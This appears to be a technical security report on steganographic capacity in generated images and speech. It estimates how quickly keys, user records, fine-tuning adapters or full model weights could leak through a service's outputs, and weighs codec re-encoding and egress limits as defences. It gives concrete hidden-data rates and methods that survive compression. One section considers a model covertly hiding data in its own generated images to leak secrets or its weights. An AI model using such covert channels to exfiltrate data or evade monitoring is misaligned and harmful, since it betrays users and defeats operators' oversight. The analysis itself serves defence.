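Re-encoding lowers picture quality. The 10,240 bits are 1,280 bytes, while a JPEG of a 256 by 256 image at quality 70 can take more than ten times that. The decoder fills in whatever the symbols leave out, and it is most likely to get lettering, small faces and fine patterns wrong. Users never see the original of a generated image, so slightly different bricks in a wall do no harm, though a misspelled sign is still a defect. Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel would therefore overstate the loss of quality, and an operator would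 learn more by asking users to rate the results. Pictures from a generator that already builds them from symbols would lose no quality, because the gateway could take the symbols from the server and decode them itself.

The ceiling of 10,240 bits can't be exceeded, but it is about five times what a sender can deliver by hiding data in a generator's starting noise. That method carries about 0.031 bits per pixel after JPEG compression at quality 50, which would be about 2,000 bits in an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Some senders could come close to the ceiling. An intruder on the server can run the same tokenizer, choose the symbols directly, and send a picture that converts back into mostly the same list. In *Provably Secure Robust Image Steganography via Cross-Modal Error Correction*, the receiver already reads the message by converting the picture back into symbols and correcting the errors.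 A sender who also needs the picture to look normal has fewer lists to choose from, but the counting argument doesn't show how many fewer.

For larger images, the limit depends on how many pixels each symbol covers. With 1,024 symbols for a 256 by 256 image, each symbol covers 8 by 8 pixels. At that density, a 1024 by 1024 image needs 16,384 symbols and can carry up to 163,840 bits, several times the planning rate of 30,000 bits per megapixel for data that survives JPEG. To guarantee less than 30,000 bits with the same codebook, the gateway could use at most about 3,000 symbols, or one for every 350 pixels.

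## Bits that survive in generated speech and music

One channel of uncompressed CD-quality sound has 44,100 samples per second at 16 bits each, or 705,600 bits per second. A server-level sender who changes only the last bit of each sample can hide 44,100 bits per second, and listeners would rarely notice. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) note in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* that this method has high capacity but fails once the sound is compressed or its samples are rounded again. The rate therefore applies only to services that deliver uncompressed or losslessly compressed audio.

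### Ordinary compression

MP3, OGG Vorbis, AAC and Opus split sound into frequency bands and store each band only as precisely as the ear requires. An MP3 file at 128 kilobits per second uses less than a fifth as many bits as the uncompressed recording.

Yang and colleagues' APC (Asymmetric Phase Coding) hides a signed message in a recording so that anyone can check who issued it. It stores one copy of the message in the phases of certain frequencies (the point each wave has reached in its cycle) and another in the relative strengths of neighbouring frequencies. Compression disturbs phase more than strength, so the second copy serves as a backup. In an earlier version of the system, the phase copy survived MP3 compression in 83.4% of 1,000 speech clips, and the strength copy allowed the message to be recovered in another 14.1%.

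The coded message is 1,160 bits long, of which 240 are redundancy for error correction. The remaining 920 bits hold a 49-byte text, a 64-byte digital signature and a two-byte length field. A thief would not need the signature and could use its 64 bytes for stolen data. The signature verifies only if the receiver has recovered the message without error, so the paper counts complete messages as well as correct bits.

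In the main test, the receiver verified between 98.3% and 99.8% of 1,905 ten-second clips of read speech, depending on the treatment. Treatments included MP3 and OGG compression at 128 kbps, resampling, and silencing the last 10% or 20% of the clip. The message ends before the silence begins, so the results for silenced clips are not evidence that it resists cropping. Yang and colleagues included a harder test, silencing the start of the clip, in a second set of experiments on 1,000 speech clips and 968 music clips.

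| Treatment | Speech, messages recovered | Music, messages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| MP3, 128 kbps, five times in a row | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| OGG Vorbis, 128 kbps | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Opus, 96 kbps | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| 5% of packets lost | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Samples rounded to 12 bits | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| First 40% silenced | 92.3% | 97.8% |

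A ten-second clip that carries 920 net bits has a rate of 92 bits per second. Both copies of the message fit into 4.09 seconds, however, which gives about 225 bits per second. The evidence for this higher rate is weaker because the test of short clips used only 30 recordings. In clips of 4.1 to 6 seconds, 29 of the 30 messages survived MP3 compression, and all 30 survived in clips of 8 and 10 seconds.

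There is better evidence for a rate between these two. An optional mode adds 99 bytes that tie the signature to the recording, raising the message to 1,712 net bits, or 171 bits per second over ten seconds. After MP3 compression, 96.1% of the 1,905 clips still passed verification.

The format can carry more than 225 bits per second. Its longest message has 1,800 net bits and fits into 6.69 seconds, which is 269 bits per second. It also has about 646 phase positions per second, most of which stay empty in a ten-second clip. A sender who filled all of them with new data, with the same share of redundancy, could send about 510 net bits per second. This would change more of the sound and leave no backup copy, so it would probably reduce quality and reliability. A defender should treat 225 bits per second as a demonstrated rate and allow for roughly twice as much.

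Noise-suppression software removes more of the message than compression does. Yang and colleagues ran two programs, at their default settings, on 300 marked clips. 82.7% of the messages survived one program and 62.0% survived the other. A thief who lost 38% of the messages could resend them and still average 57 bits per second at the ten-second rate.

These rates don't measure how easily a monitor would notice the data. APC sets each phase it uses to one of two fixed values, which should leave a clear statistical trace. A thief who had to avoid detection would need to make subtler changes and would probably send less data.

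### Learned watermarks

Learned watermarks, which neural networks embed and read, carry much shorter messages than APC. AudioSeal carries 16 bits, WavMark 32, and SilentCipher 32 or 40.

For a fixed payload, the number of bits per second depends on the length of the recording. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, tested AudioSeal and WavMark with 16-bit payloads in three-second clips, which is 5.3 bits per second. WavMark's full message is 32 bits, but 16 of them are a fixed pattern used to find the message. Even SilentCipher's 40 bits would be only 13 bits per second if they fitted into three seconds. APC's rate of 225 bits per second is about 40 times AudioSeal's.

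In return, the learned systems alter the sound less. PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, compares a recording with the original and predicts how listeners would rate it, on a scale from about 1 to 4.64. On the 1,905 speech clips, AudioSeal scored 4.45, WavMark 4.12 and APC 3.82. Much of this difference comes from the size of the message. On 30 clips from recorded talks, an earlier version of APC scored 4.20 with a 16-bit message and 3.52 with the full 1,160 bits, while AudioSeal scored 4.49.

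A sender can also trade some reliability for quality. With a gentler setting, APC's score on the speech clips rose to 4.11, about the same as WavMark's. The share of messages that survived fell from 98.3% to 95.1% under OGG compression and from 99.7% to 99.4% under MP3. The loss of sound quality from hiding 225 bits per second is therefore unlikely to deter a thief.

Short messages can also survive stronger compression. Every AudioSeal message survived intact after MP3 compression at 32 kbps, a quarter of the bitrate in APC's main test. But adding white noise 20 decibels weaker than the speech, a faint but audible hiss, cut the share of intact messages to 34.8% for AudioSeal and 1.5% for WavMark.

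The messages are short because these systems are designed to identify a recording's source, and their length is not a measured limit. Most of the learned watermarks that Yang and colleagues compare carry 16 bits, but one, GROOT, carries 100. Better training might also raise the capacity of audio watermarks, as it did for image watermarks.

### How neural codecs remove hidden data

A codec is a program that compresses and decompresses audio. MP3 stores a rounded description of the sound, whereas a neural codec stores a compact code and uses a neural network to generate a new waveform from it. EnCodec, a widely used example from Meta, works in three steps:

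1. An encoder network converts each second of audio into 75 lists of 128 numbers.
2. A quantizer replaces each list with the most similar entry in a fixed table. A second table approximates the remaining error, a third approximates what is left after that, and so on. The file stores only the numbers of the chosen entries.
3. A decoder network generates a waveform from those entries.

Each table has 1,024 entries, so each choice takes 10 bits. At 75 choices per second, each table uses 750 bits per second. EnCodec runs at 1.5 kbps with two tables and at 24 kbps with 32.

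Hidden data survives only if it changes which entries the quantizer chooses. A faint change to the waveform often leads to the same entries, and then it is lost completely. The codec also learns to keep what listeners can hear, so it may discard the inaudible changes that make up a watermark.

Brulec and colleagues measured this loss by changing the lists of numbers directly, decoding them to sound and encoding the sound again. At 6 kbps, about 16% of a random change survived in its original direction, compared with about 38% of a change that a network had learned to make. Shuffling the learned changes in time lowered their survival only to 32%, but shuffling them among the 128 positions in each list lowered it to 17%. Some positions therefore preserve hidden data much better than others, and a network can learn to use them.

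### Marks designed for neural codecs

Several systems from 2026 hide the message in a codec's internal numbers instead of the finished waveform. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) tested one such system on 2,620 recordings of read speech. The recordings last 7.4 seconds on average, so a 16-bit message in each is about 2.2 bits per second. The table gives the share of bits that the receiver read correctly, where 50% is no better than guessing.

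| Codec applied to the marked speech | WavMark | AudioSeal | NeuMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 12 kbps | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 50% | 61% | 98% |
| EnCodec, 3 kbps | 50% | 53% | 92% |
| DAC, 24 kHz | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| DAC, 16 kHz | 50% | 31% | 100% |
| WavTokenizer | 50% | 50% | 54% |

EnCodec at 3 kbps leaves at most 0.04 net bits of AudioSeal's 16-bit message but 9.6 bits of NeuMark's, according to the error-rate formula. An operator who tested this codec only on AudioSeal would conclude that it removes nearly all hidden data. NeuMark's message also survived DAC, another neural codec, although NeuMark's training included only EnCodec.

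WavTokenizer was the only codec that nearly erased NeuMark's message. It uses a single table, which leaves little room for anything except speech. At 54% accuracy, each message carries at most 0.07 net bits by the formula, or about one bit per 100 seconds of speech.

NeuMark's robustness comes with a large loss of quality. Its PESQ score was 2.32, against 4.43 for AudioSeal. Part of this loss comes from the codec NeuMark uses to rebuild the speech, since the score rises to 3.35 when its output is compared with rebuilt speech that carries no message. If a service's generator already uses such a codec, its speech already has that part of the loss, so users would notice less of a difference.

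Brulec and colleagues built DeltaMark, which uses a similar approach to hide 16 bits in three seconds of speech. They counted a message as delivered only if the receiver detected it and read all 16 bits correctly.

| Codec applied to the marked speech | AudioSeal, complete messages | DeltaMark, complete messages | DeltaMark, bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.4% | 5.2 |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 65.0% | 84.0% | 4.5 |
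| EnCodec, 24 kbps, four times in a row | 0.6% | 24.6% | 1.3 |
| EnCodec, 12 kbps | 19.8% | 75.8% | 4.0 |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 0.1% | 37.0% | 2.0 |
| EnCodec, 3 kbps | 0% | 4.1% | 0.2 |
| EnCodec, 1.5 kbps | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TiCodec | 0% | 0% | 0 |

WavMark delivered nothing through any of these codecs. DeltaMark's advantage doesn't depend entirely on training with EnCodec. A version trained without codec damage still delivered 63.1% of its messages at 24 kbps and did better than AudioSeal at 12 and 6 kbps.

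Better error correction could raise these rates. If errors affected each bit independently, a delivery rate of 37.0% would mean that the receiver read about 94% of the bits correctly. The formula would then allow 3.6 net bits per second instead of 2.0. Even when almost no complete message survives, the mark may remain detectable. At 3 kbps, the detector flagged 54.6% of marked clips and only 1.3% of unmarked ones, so a sender could signal a bit by choosing whether to mark a clip.

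Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, hid 32 bits in clips of up to 2.5 seconds, or 12.8 bits per second in the longest clips. They used 1,000 clips to test three versions of the system, which differ in how much of their training involved EnCodec.

| Training | Accuracy before EnCodec | Accuracy after EnCodec | Net bits per second after EnCodec | PESQ |
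|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 99.8% | 78.8% | 3.3 | 3.73 |
| Focused on EnCodec | 100% | 95.6% | 9.5 | 3.51 |
| Heavily weighted to EnCodec | 100% | 97.1% | 10.4 | 3.43 |

These results are for EnCodec at a sampling rate of 24 kHz, and the paper does not compare bitrates. Resampling the speech to 16 kHz before encoding lowered accuracy to close to 50% for all three versions. It is therefore a simple way to strengthen the cleaning, at least against this system, though it also removes the highest frequencies.

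### Data hidden in the choice of tokens

Many speech and music generators, like language models, produce a sequence of tokens. Each token stands for a short piece of sound, and a decoder turns the sequence into audio. *MARC* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) hides 12 bits in the choice of tokens. It sorts the tokens into 20 groups, keeping together, where possible, tokens that codecs tend to confuse with each other. At each step, the message and a secret key determine which group becomes more likely. A codec may replace one token with another, but the message survives if both belong to the same group.

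On dialogue from the speech model SpiritLM, the receiver read 98% of the bits correctly before processing and 99% after EnCodec at 24 kbps, a difference that could be chance. Across nine codecs and other treatments that rebuild the sound, accuracy stayed between 95% and 99%. On music from MusicGen, accuracy was 97% before processing, 86% after EnCodec and 77% after the two most damaging codecs.

These accuracies can't be used as leak rates, because the verifier already has the expected message, which it uses to line up the audio, and a check value computed from that message. Having both is reasonable when confirming the origin of a recording, but someone receiving stolen data wouldn't have the data in advance. With the wrong secret key and the wrong check value, accuracy on SpiritLM fell to 52%.

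The experiment is more useful for showing how much data the tokens could carry. Xu and colleagues spread the 12 bits over 384 steps, so each bit takes 32 tokens. A free choice among 20 equally likely groups would carry up to 4.3 bits per token, or about 1,660 bits over the same sequence. The practical figure is lower because, in a real generator, some groups are far more likely than others, and the receiver would misread some tokens. As with image generators, the sender needs control of the sampling code to use this method.

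### The ceiling set by a codec's bitrate

The limit for re-encoded images also applies to audio, with the codec's bitrate in place of the number of symbols. If a gateway re-encodes every outgoing recording at R bits per second and sends only the decoded sound, a recording of T seconds has at most 2^(RT) possible outputs, so it can carry at most RT hidden bits, or R bits per second.

EnCodec offers values of R from 1,500 to 24,000 bits per second, and DAC uses about 8,000 with all nine of its tables. SpeechTokenizer, the codec inside NeuMark, uses eight tables 50 times a second, for a total of 4,000 bits per second. Codecs with a single table can go below 1,000. For example, a table of 4,096 entries used 75 times a second gives 900.

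The next table compares the ceiling with the rate at which complete messages arrived. The MP3 figure is APC's rate at 4.09 seconds, reduced to account for the one message in 30 that failed. The other figures are for DeltaMark.

| Codec | Ceiling, bits per second | Measured, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| MP3, 128 kbps | 128,000 | 218 |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 24,000 | 4.5 |
| EnCodec, 12 kbps | 12,000 | 4.0 |
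| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 6,000 | 2.0 |
| EnCodec, 3 kbps | 3,000 | 0.2 |
| EnCodec, 1.5 kbps | 1,500 | 0 |

At 6 kbps and above, EnCodec's ceiling is roughly 3,000 to 5,000 times the measured rate. Part of this gap exists because the code also has to describe the words and the voice, so hidden data can't use all of it. The experiment accounts for another part, since DeltaMark sends only 16 bits in three seconds and so could not exceed 5.3 bits per second, however much the codec let through.

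As with images, an intruder might hide much more data by choosing the table entries directly, but the decoded sound may produce different entries when the gateway encodes it again. Hu and colleagues tried to train a system that passed its message through the quantizer, but they abandoned the design after accuracy stayed below about 70%. One preliminary attempt with one architecture is weak evidence that the approach can't work.

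Even a ceiling of 1.5 kbps is too high to block small payloads, since it is almost seven times the rate that APC achieves through MP3. Lowering it further damages the sound, and the loss is already noticeable at ordinary settings. In tests by Hu and colleagues, clean speech scored 4.64 on PESQ before EnCodec at 24 kHz and 3.63 afterward. Speech passed through the versions they tested of HiFi-Codec, another neural codec, scored about 2.5 to 2.6. Cleaning with EnCodec may therefore reduce quality more than hiding data with APC does, although the scores for the two methods come from different recordings.

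A voice service could set a much lower limit on hidden data by sending the gateway text instead of sound and having the gateway speak it in a fixed voice. At 150 words per minute, plain text takes about 120 bits per second, and any hidden data has to be in the words. The service would lose control over tone and timing, and the method doesn't work for music.

### Live calls, music and long recordings

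These experiments used finished recordings, so they are only indirect evidence about live voice services. APC's result with lost packets comes from a simulation. Its message needs at least 4.09 seconds of speech, so a shorter reply could carry only a smaller message. Live systems may also change the speed of speech to keep up with the connection. When Wu and colleagues varied the speed by up to 20%, accuracy fell to 51% for WavMark, 52% for AudioSeal and 82% for NeuMark. Changing the speed mainly disrupts the timing the receiver needs to read the message. A receiver who tried several speeds might still recover it, so speed changes alone aren't a reliable defense.

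The evidence for music is also incomplete. APC's messages survived compression in music about as well as in speech, but PESQ predicts speech quality, so it can't show how audible the changes are in a song. The tests of NeuMark, DeltaMark and Hu and colleagues' system used only speech. MARC's tests included music, but its verifier knows the message, so the results can't be used to estimate capacity.

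A rate measured over a few seconds of audio may not hold for an hour. At 225 bits per second, an hour of speech would carry 810,000 bits, but real recordings contain pauses, edits and changes in sound quality. APC's results vary with the material. On telephone speech, 94.4% of the messages were readable before compression and 72.2% after OGG at 128 kbps. A version that used lower frequencies recovered all of them, so a sender who adapts to the recording can avoid much of this loss. A longer recording also gives a detector more evidence. If the square-root law applies, an hour of audio can safely carry only about 19 times as much hidden data as ten seconds, though it is 360 times as long.

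## Time to leak a key, a user's records or a full set of weights

The measured cases range from about 10 hidden bits per image to 456,509. The leak-time formula turns these rates into days:

T = S / (f n c)

The time to leak a payload, in days, is its size S divided by the hidden bits that reach the receiver each day, where f is the share of files that the sender controls and the receiver collects. For audio, n is the seconds of sound per day and c is the hidden bits per second.

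### Payload sizes

A 256-bit encryption key is the smallest payload considered here. A 10-kilobyte user record is about 300 times larger and can hold roughly 1,700 words of plain text, such as contact details and a few pages of messages.

A fine-tuning adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without altering the original weights. Adapters commonly take up 10 to 200 megabytes. If a company customizes a public model, the adapter may contain its only secret weights, so a thief would need to take only the adapter.

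A full set of weights takes up two bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision and one byte at 8-bit. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. The leading closed models are probably much larger. Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 3 terabytes at 8 bits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 3.6 terabytes, for a model similar to GPT-4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mentions "multi-terabyte model weights" in its list of security controls but gives no exact size.

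One terabyte is therefore a low estimate for a leading model, and the leak times below cover both 1 and 5 terabytes. A thief could shorten these times by shrinking the weights with lossy compression.

| Payload | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 256 |
| One user's record | 10 kB | 80,000 |
| Fine-tuning adapter | 10 to 200 MB | 80 million to 1.6 billion |
| Records of a million users | 10 GB | 80 billion |
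| Weights, low estimate | 1 TB | 8 trillion |
| Weights, higher estimate | 5 TB | 40 trillion |

### Daily traffic

In 2025, ChatGPT users generated more than 700 million images in about a week after OpenAI upgraded its image generator, according to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT users have generated over 700M images since last week, OpenAI says*. That is roughly 100 million a day, the figure used in the estimates below.

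OpenAI's newest count is much higher, at around 4 billion images a week, or about 570 million a day, according to a Digital Trends item on ChatGPT Images 2.6. This covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface that other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

Other figures make this count plausible. OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT messages focused on multimedia rose to 7.8% after the release of Images 2.0 in April 2026. TechRound gives an earlier total of 2.5 billion prompts a day, which OpenAI confirmed. Multiplying the two gives about 195 million multimedia messages a day. The number of images could be lower, because some of those messages ask ChatGPT to analyse or find media instead of making it. It could also be higher, because the prompt total is older than the image count and covers only ChatGPT, and one prompt can produce several images. The Free Press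 Journal reports that India alone accounted for more than 1 billion images in less than a month after Images 2.0 came out, or at least 33 million a day.

Comparable counts for generated audio are hard to find. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users and, in one scenario, 30 minutes of speech for each, or 50 million hours a day. Because that total rests on assumed usage, the estimates below use a more cautious round number of one million hours a day.

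For text, the baseline here, Rinberg and colleagues assumed about 1 terabyte a day. Public counts of tokens (words or parts of words) suggest somewhat larger amounts. OpenAI's programming interface processed about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, and Google's services processed about a quadrillion a month by July 2025. Both counts include input as well as output. If a tenth of the tokens were output and each took two bytes, OpenAI's interface would have sent about 1.7 terabytes a day and Google's services about 6.6. Both totals have probably grown since.

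Images take up far more traffic than text. Brown and colleagues estimate 1.5 megabytes for a compressed image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, so 100 million images a day come to 150 terabytes. At the planning rate of 30,000 hidden bits per megapixel, hidden data would make up about 0.25% of that traffic, or nearly 400 gigabytes a day. The same share of 1 terabyte of text is 2.5 gigabytes, so a hidden share that would be tolerable in text can be far too high in images.

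### Leak times for weights

The next table assumes 100 million images or one million hours of audio a day. The "all files" figures are a worst case, in which the sender controls every file the service sends to anyone and the receiver collects them all.

| Hidden rate | 1 TB, all files | 1 TB, 1% of files | 5 TB, all files | 5 TB, 1% of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless image, 456,509 bits | 4 hours | 18 days | 21 hours | 88 days |
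| Data in a generator's noise, after JPEG, 8,100 bits | 10 days | 2.7 years | 49 days | 14 years |
| Chunky Seal, after JPEG, 927 bits | 86 days | 24 years | 1.2 years | 118 years |
| Pulsar, after JPEG, 10 bits | 22 years | 2,200 years | 110 years | 11,000 years |
| Speech after MP3, 225 bits per second | 10 days | 2.7 years | 49 days | 14 years |
| Speech after EnCodec at 24 kbps, 4.5 bits per second | 1.4 years | 135 years | 6.8 years | 680 years |

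At 225 bits per second, hiding one terabyte takes about 1,100 years of audio, but a service that sends a million hours a day produces that much audio in ten days. The times match those for 8,100 bits per image because both channels carry 810 billion bits a day.

In the lossless case, the weights could be leaked before anyone had time to react. Requiring higher picture quality would not slow the leak much. Petrov and colleagues calculated that the capacity of their handcrafted scheme ranges from 623,232 bits per image at a PSNR of 36 decibels to 311,616 at 48, so leaking one terabyte would take between three and six hours. Compression after the image leaves the sender's control slows the leak much more, as the other image rows show, although those rows also differ in hiding method and image size.

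The table gives only the time to send the data. Decoding may take much longer if the receiver has to run an image generator backward, but a thief could store the images and decode them later.

Reading data from speech takes far less computation. Yang and colleagues checked a signed ten-second clip in 3.17 milliseconds on one processor core. If that speed held, one core could read a terabyte of hidden data from audio in about four months.

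Hiding the data also takes computing power. In the 86-day case, the intruder would have to run Chunky Seal's billion-parameter hiding network 8.6 billion times on the operator's machines. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that the network's size causes significant delays and makes it hard to deploy at scale. An operator might notice the extra load or slower service before noticing anything unusual about the images.

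An image that carries only 10 bits has no room for a label giving its position in a terabyte of data, since each label would need 40 bits. The receiver would have to work out the order from something else, such as the time each image arrived.

### The chance of finishing before discovery

Brown and colleagues turn a leak time into a chance of success. If the operator has a fixed probability p of discovering the theft on any given day, the chance that it finishes undiscovered is

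(1 − p)^T.

They assume that p is 0.1% a day. For the leak times in the table, the thief then has a 99% chance of completing a 10-day leak and a 92% chance of completing one of 86 days. The chance falls to 37% for a leak of 2.7 years and to about 0.03% for one of 22 years. These results depend heavily on p. If it were 1% a day, the 86-day leak would succeed 42% of the time, and the 2.7-year leak about once in 20,000 attempts.

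Assuming a fixed daily probability of detection probably understates the risk of the fastest leaks. An intruder who altered every image would give the operator far more to notice each day than one who altered 1%, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out. The problem is worse for hiding methods that leave statistical traces, because under the square-root law a thief could not sustain the rates in the table while keeping the risk constant.

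### How many files a thief can collect

Brown and colleagues also give a value for f in their model. Their attacker has already taken over the server and receives the hidden data through fake accounts. They assume that up to 200,000 of 100 million daily users, or 0.2%, could be fake before the activity became easy to detect. On that assumption, even the 1% columns in the table overstate f by a factor of five.

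Their estimate of the hidden rate is less cautious. They base it on text, where published methods hide up to 5 bits in a word of about 40 bits, and round that share down to 10% of the output. For simplicity, they apply the same 10% to images and audio, which gives 1.2 million bits in a 1.5-megabyte image and 12,800 bits per second of MP3 audio. The image figure is 40 times the planning rate for recompressed images, and the audio figure is 57 times what Yang and colleagues achieved through MP3.

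The next table shows how much this changes the result for their 3.6-terabyte model with uncompressed weights. The second column uses their assumptions. The third keeps their 10% figure for text but uses 30,000 bits per image and 225 bits per second of speech.

| Daily output to each of 200,000 accounts | 10% of all output hidden | Measured rates for images and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 16 years |
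| Text and one image | 118 days | 7.3 years |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 314 days |

The measured rates make the theft 20 to 50 times slower when images or speech are involved. Adding images and speech to a text service still cuts the time from 16 years to less than one, mostly because of speech. Half an hour of speech carries 405,000 hidden bits, as much as 13 or 14 images at the planning rate.

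The 10% assumption remains reasonable for files that are not recompressed. In a lossless grey image, the handcrafted scheme of Petrov and colleagues hides data equal to 29% of the image's uncompressed size.

### Leaks of keys, records and adapters

Small payloads need so few files that a large service's daily traffic hardly affects how long they take to leak. The next table therefore gives the number of images, or the amount of speech, needed to carry each payload.

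| Payload | Images at 456,509 bits | Images at 8,100 bits | Images at 927 bits | Images at 10 bits | Speech at 225 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 4 seconds |
| 10 kB record | 1 | 10 | 87 | 8,000 | 6 minutes |
| 10 MB adapter | 176 | 9,900 | 86,000 | 8 million | 99 hours |
| 200 MB adapter | 3,500 | 198,000 | 1.7 million | 160 million | 82 days |

The table gives four seconds of speech for a key, instead of just over one, because the rate of 225 bits per second comes from clips of at least 4.09 seconds. By Yang and colleagues' formula for the minimum length, a key without a signature would take about 2.2 seconds, and more than half of the bits would go to the header and error correction. This overhead is negligible for a terabyte of data.

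Cleaning can make it hopeless to steal weights and still leave a key almost unprotected. At 10 bits per image, leaking one terabyte would take a large service's entire output for 22 years. A key takes only 26 images (27 at the unrounded rate), which a single user could request in an afternoon. Someone who already holds an encrypted copy of the weights or of a customer database needs only the key to open it.

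Records and adapters fall between these extremes. Suppose an intruder controls 100 images a day and hides 8,100 bits in each. Sending one user's record takes ten images. A 10-megabyte adapter takes 99 days, and a 200-megabyte adapter takes more than five years. With a million images a day, which is 1% of the traffic assumed above, the intruder could send the larger adapter in under five hours and the records of a million users in ten days.

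At 927 bits per image, the same intruder would need 24 years to leak one terabyte but less than two days to leak the 200-megabyte adapter. The slower rates in the table are therefore much less reassuring for a company with a private adapter or a large customer database than for a developer that only has to protect terabytes of weights.

### Which inputs matter most

The formula multiplies and divides its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the leak time tenfold. Some inputs could be wrong by much more than others.

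| Input | Low value | High value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bits per image | 10 | 456,509 | 46,000 |
| Share of images controlled and collected | 0.2% | 100% | 500 |
| Images per day | 100 million | 570 million | 6 |
| Size of the weights | 1 TB | 5 TB | 5 |

The hidden rate has the largest effect on the time to leak. Much of the rate's range depends on whether another machine recompresses the images, and an operator knows whether that happens on its own service. If it does, the main uncertainty is the hiding method, because the 10-bit rate applies only to methods as fragile as Pulsar.

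Image size also explains part of the range. The lossless rate comes from images of 256 by 256 pixels, while Li and colleagues' measurements, which imply 8,100 bits per image, come from images of 512 by 512. Services often send larger images. If capacity grows with area, an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels would carry 16 times as much as the first size and four times as much as the second. One terabyte would then take 16 minutes instead of 4 hours at the lossless rate, and two and a half days instead of ten at the rate implied by Li and colleagues' measurements.

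The share f is harder to estimate than the table suggests, and could be much lower than the low value given there. An intruder who controls one server can use only the images that server makes. At four images a second, the server makes about 346,000 a day, and leaking one terabyte at 8,100 bits per image takes nearly eight years. The intruder must also obtain those particular images, which ordinarily go to the users who requested them.

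All the leak times for weights also assume that the machine generating the images can read the weights. Brown and colleagues note that many services generate images and voice in separate modules. An intruder on an image server could steal the image generator's weights directly, but to steal a language model's weights, the intruder would first have to move them there from another machine.

A more realistic case for a very large service combines these corrections. Suppose the service recompresses and sends 570 million 1024-by-1024-pixel images a day, and a thief's accounts collect 0.2% of them. At 32,400 bits per image, leaking one terabyte takes about seven months and five terabytes about three years. Both times are much longer than the worst cases in the first leak-time table, but seven months is short enough for the stolen model to remain valuable.

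Traffic and weight size matter less here, and an operator knows both exactly for its own service. It can also measure its hidden rate by testing known methods on its files, though this gives only the rate those methods achieve. The share a thief could collect is the hardest of the four to estimate because it depends on how many fake accounts go unnoticed.

### A model acting alone in one conversation

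The large leak rates require an intruder who controls the server and collects images from many accounts. A model acting alone in one conversation can do neither. Even if it can choose the image generator's seed, it can send only 32 bits per image. A conversation with 20 images would then carry 640 bits, enough for two encryption keys, while a 10-kilobyte record would need 2,500 images.

A model could also hide data in its choice of what the images show. How much is unknown, which matters for leaking a user's record but not for leaking the weights. Even if that choice carried 1,000 bits per image, leaking one terabyte of weights this way would take about 8 billion images.

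Even at the intruder's rate of 8,100 bits per image, the model could send only about 20 kilobytes, or two records, in 20 images. Sending one terabyte through a single conversation would take nearly a billion images, or more than 300 years if the service made one every ten seconds.

A model leaking its weights over many conversations ordinarily has no record of what it sent in the others, so it couldn't determine which part to send next. At 640 bits per conversation, one terabyte of weights is 12.5 billion pieces. If each conversation sent a random piece, many would be repeats, and sending every piece at least once would take about 24 times as many conversations as sending them in order. The model would also need access to its weights as a file, which it ordinarily lacks.

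Someone also has to receive the data. In an ordinary conversation, the images go to the user whose information is at stake, so f is zero unless that user posts them or another person can see the conversation. A leak is more plausible when the model has access to somebody else's secrets, for example through a tool that searches company files, and the person receiving the images is the thief. The model could then leak a key in the first few images.

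## Output limits that bound the leak

An egress limit is an enforced cap on how much data may leave the secured computers in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. This ceiling, unlike every estimate of hidden capacity, doesn't depend on how cleverly the sender hides the data. But customers need the outputs too, so a cap is useful only if it can protect the secret and still let out enough data to run the service.

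### Large weights behind a slow connection

Ryan Greenblatt argued for output limits in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most files worth stealing, such as emails and source code, are small, but model weights are so large that a connection fast enough for a model's answers may be too slow to send out its weights.

Greenblatt compared the size of a model with all the text it would ever write. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model reads about 20 tokens for each of its parameters. If customers wanted far more text than the model was trained on, the developer would do better to spend the money on training a stronger model, so lifetime output should be at most 100 times the training text. In Greenblatt's example, a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total.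 Compressed to a tenth of a bit per token, the books take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

That compression rate is optimistic. In a small experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but reaching a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that caps could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence. He offered these as guesses and said he was not a security expert.

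In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems, along with its model Claude Opus 4. Unusually heavy outbound traffic can reveal a theft, and the company's systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until an intruder who has already compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. The announcement gives no rate. Anthropic says that setting the limits also forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the controls among measures against criminals and other non-state thieves.

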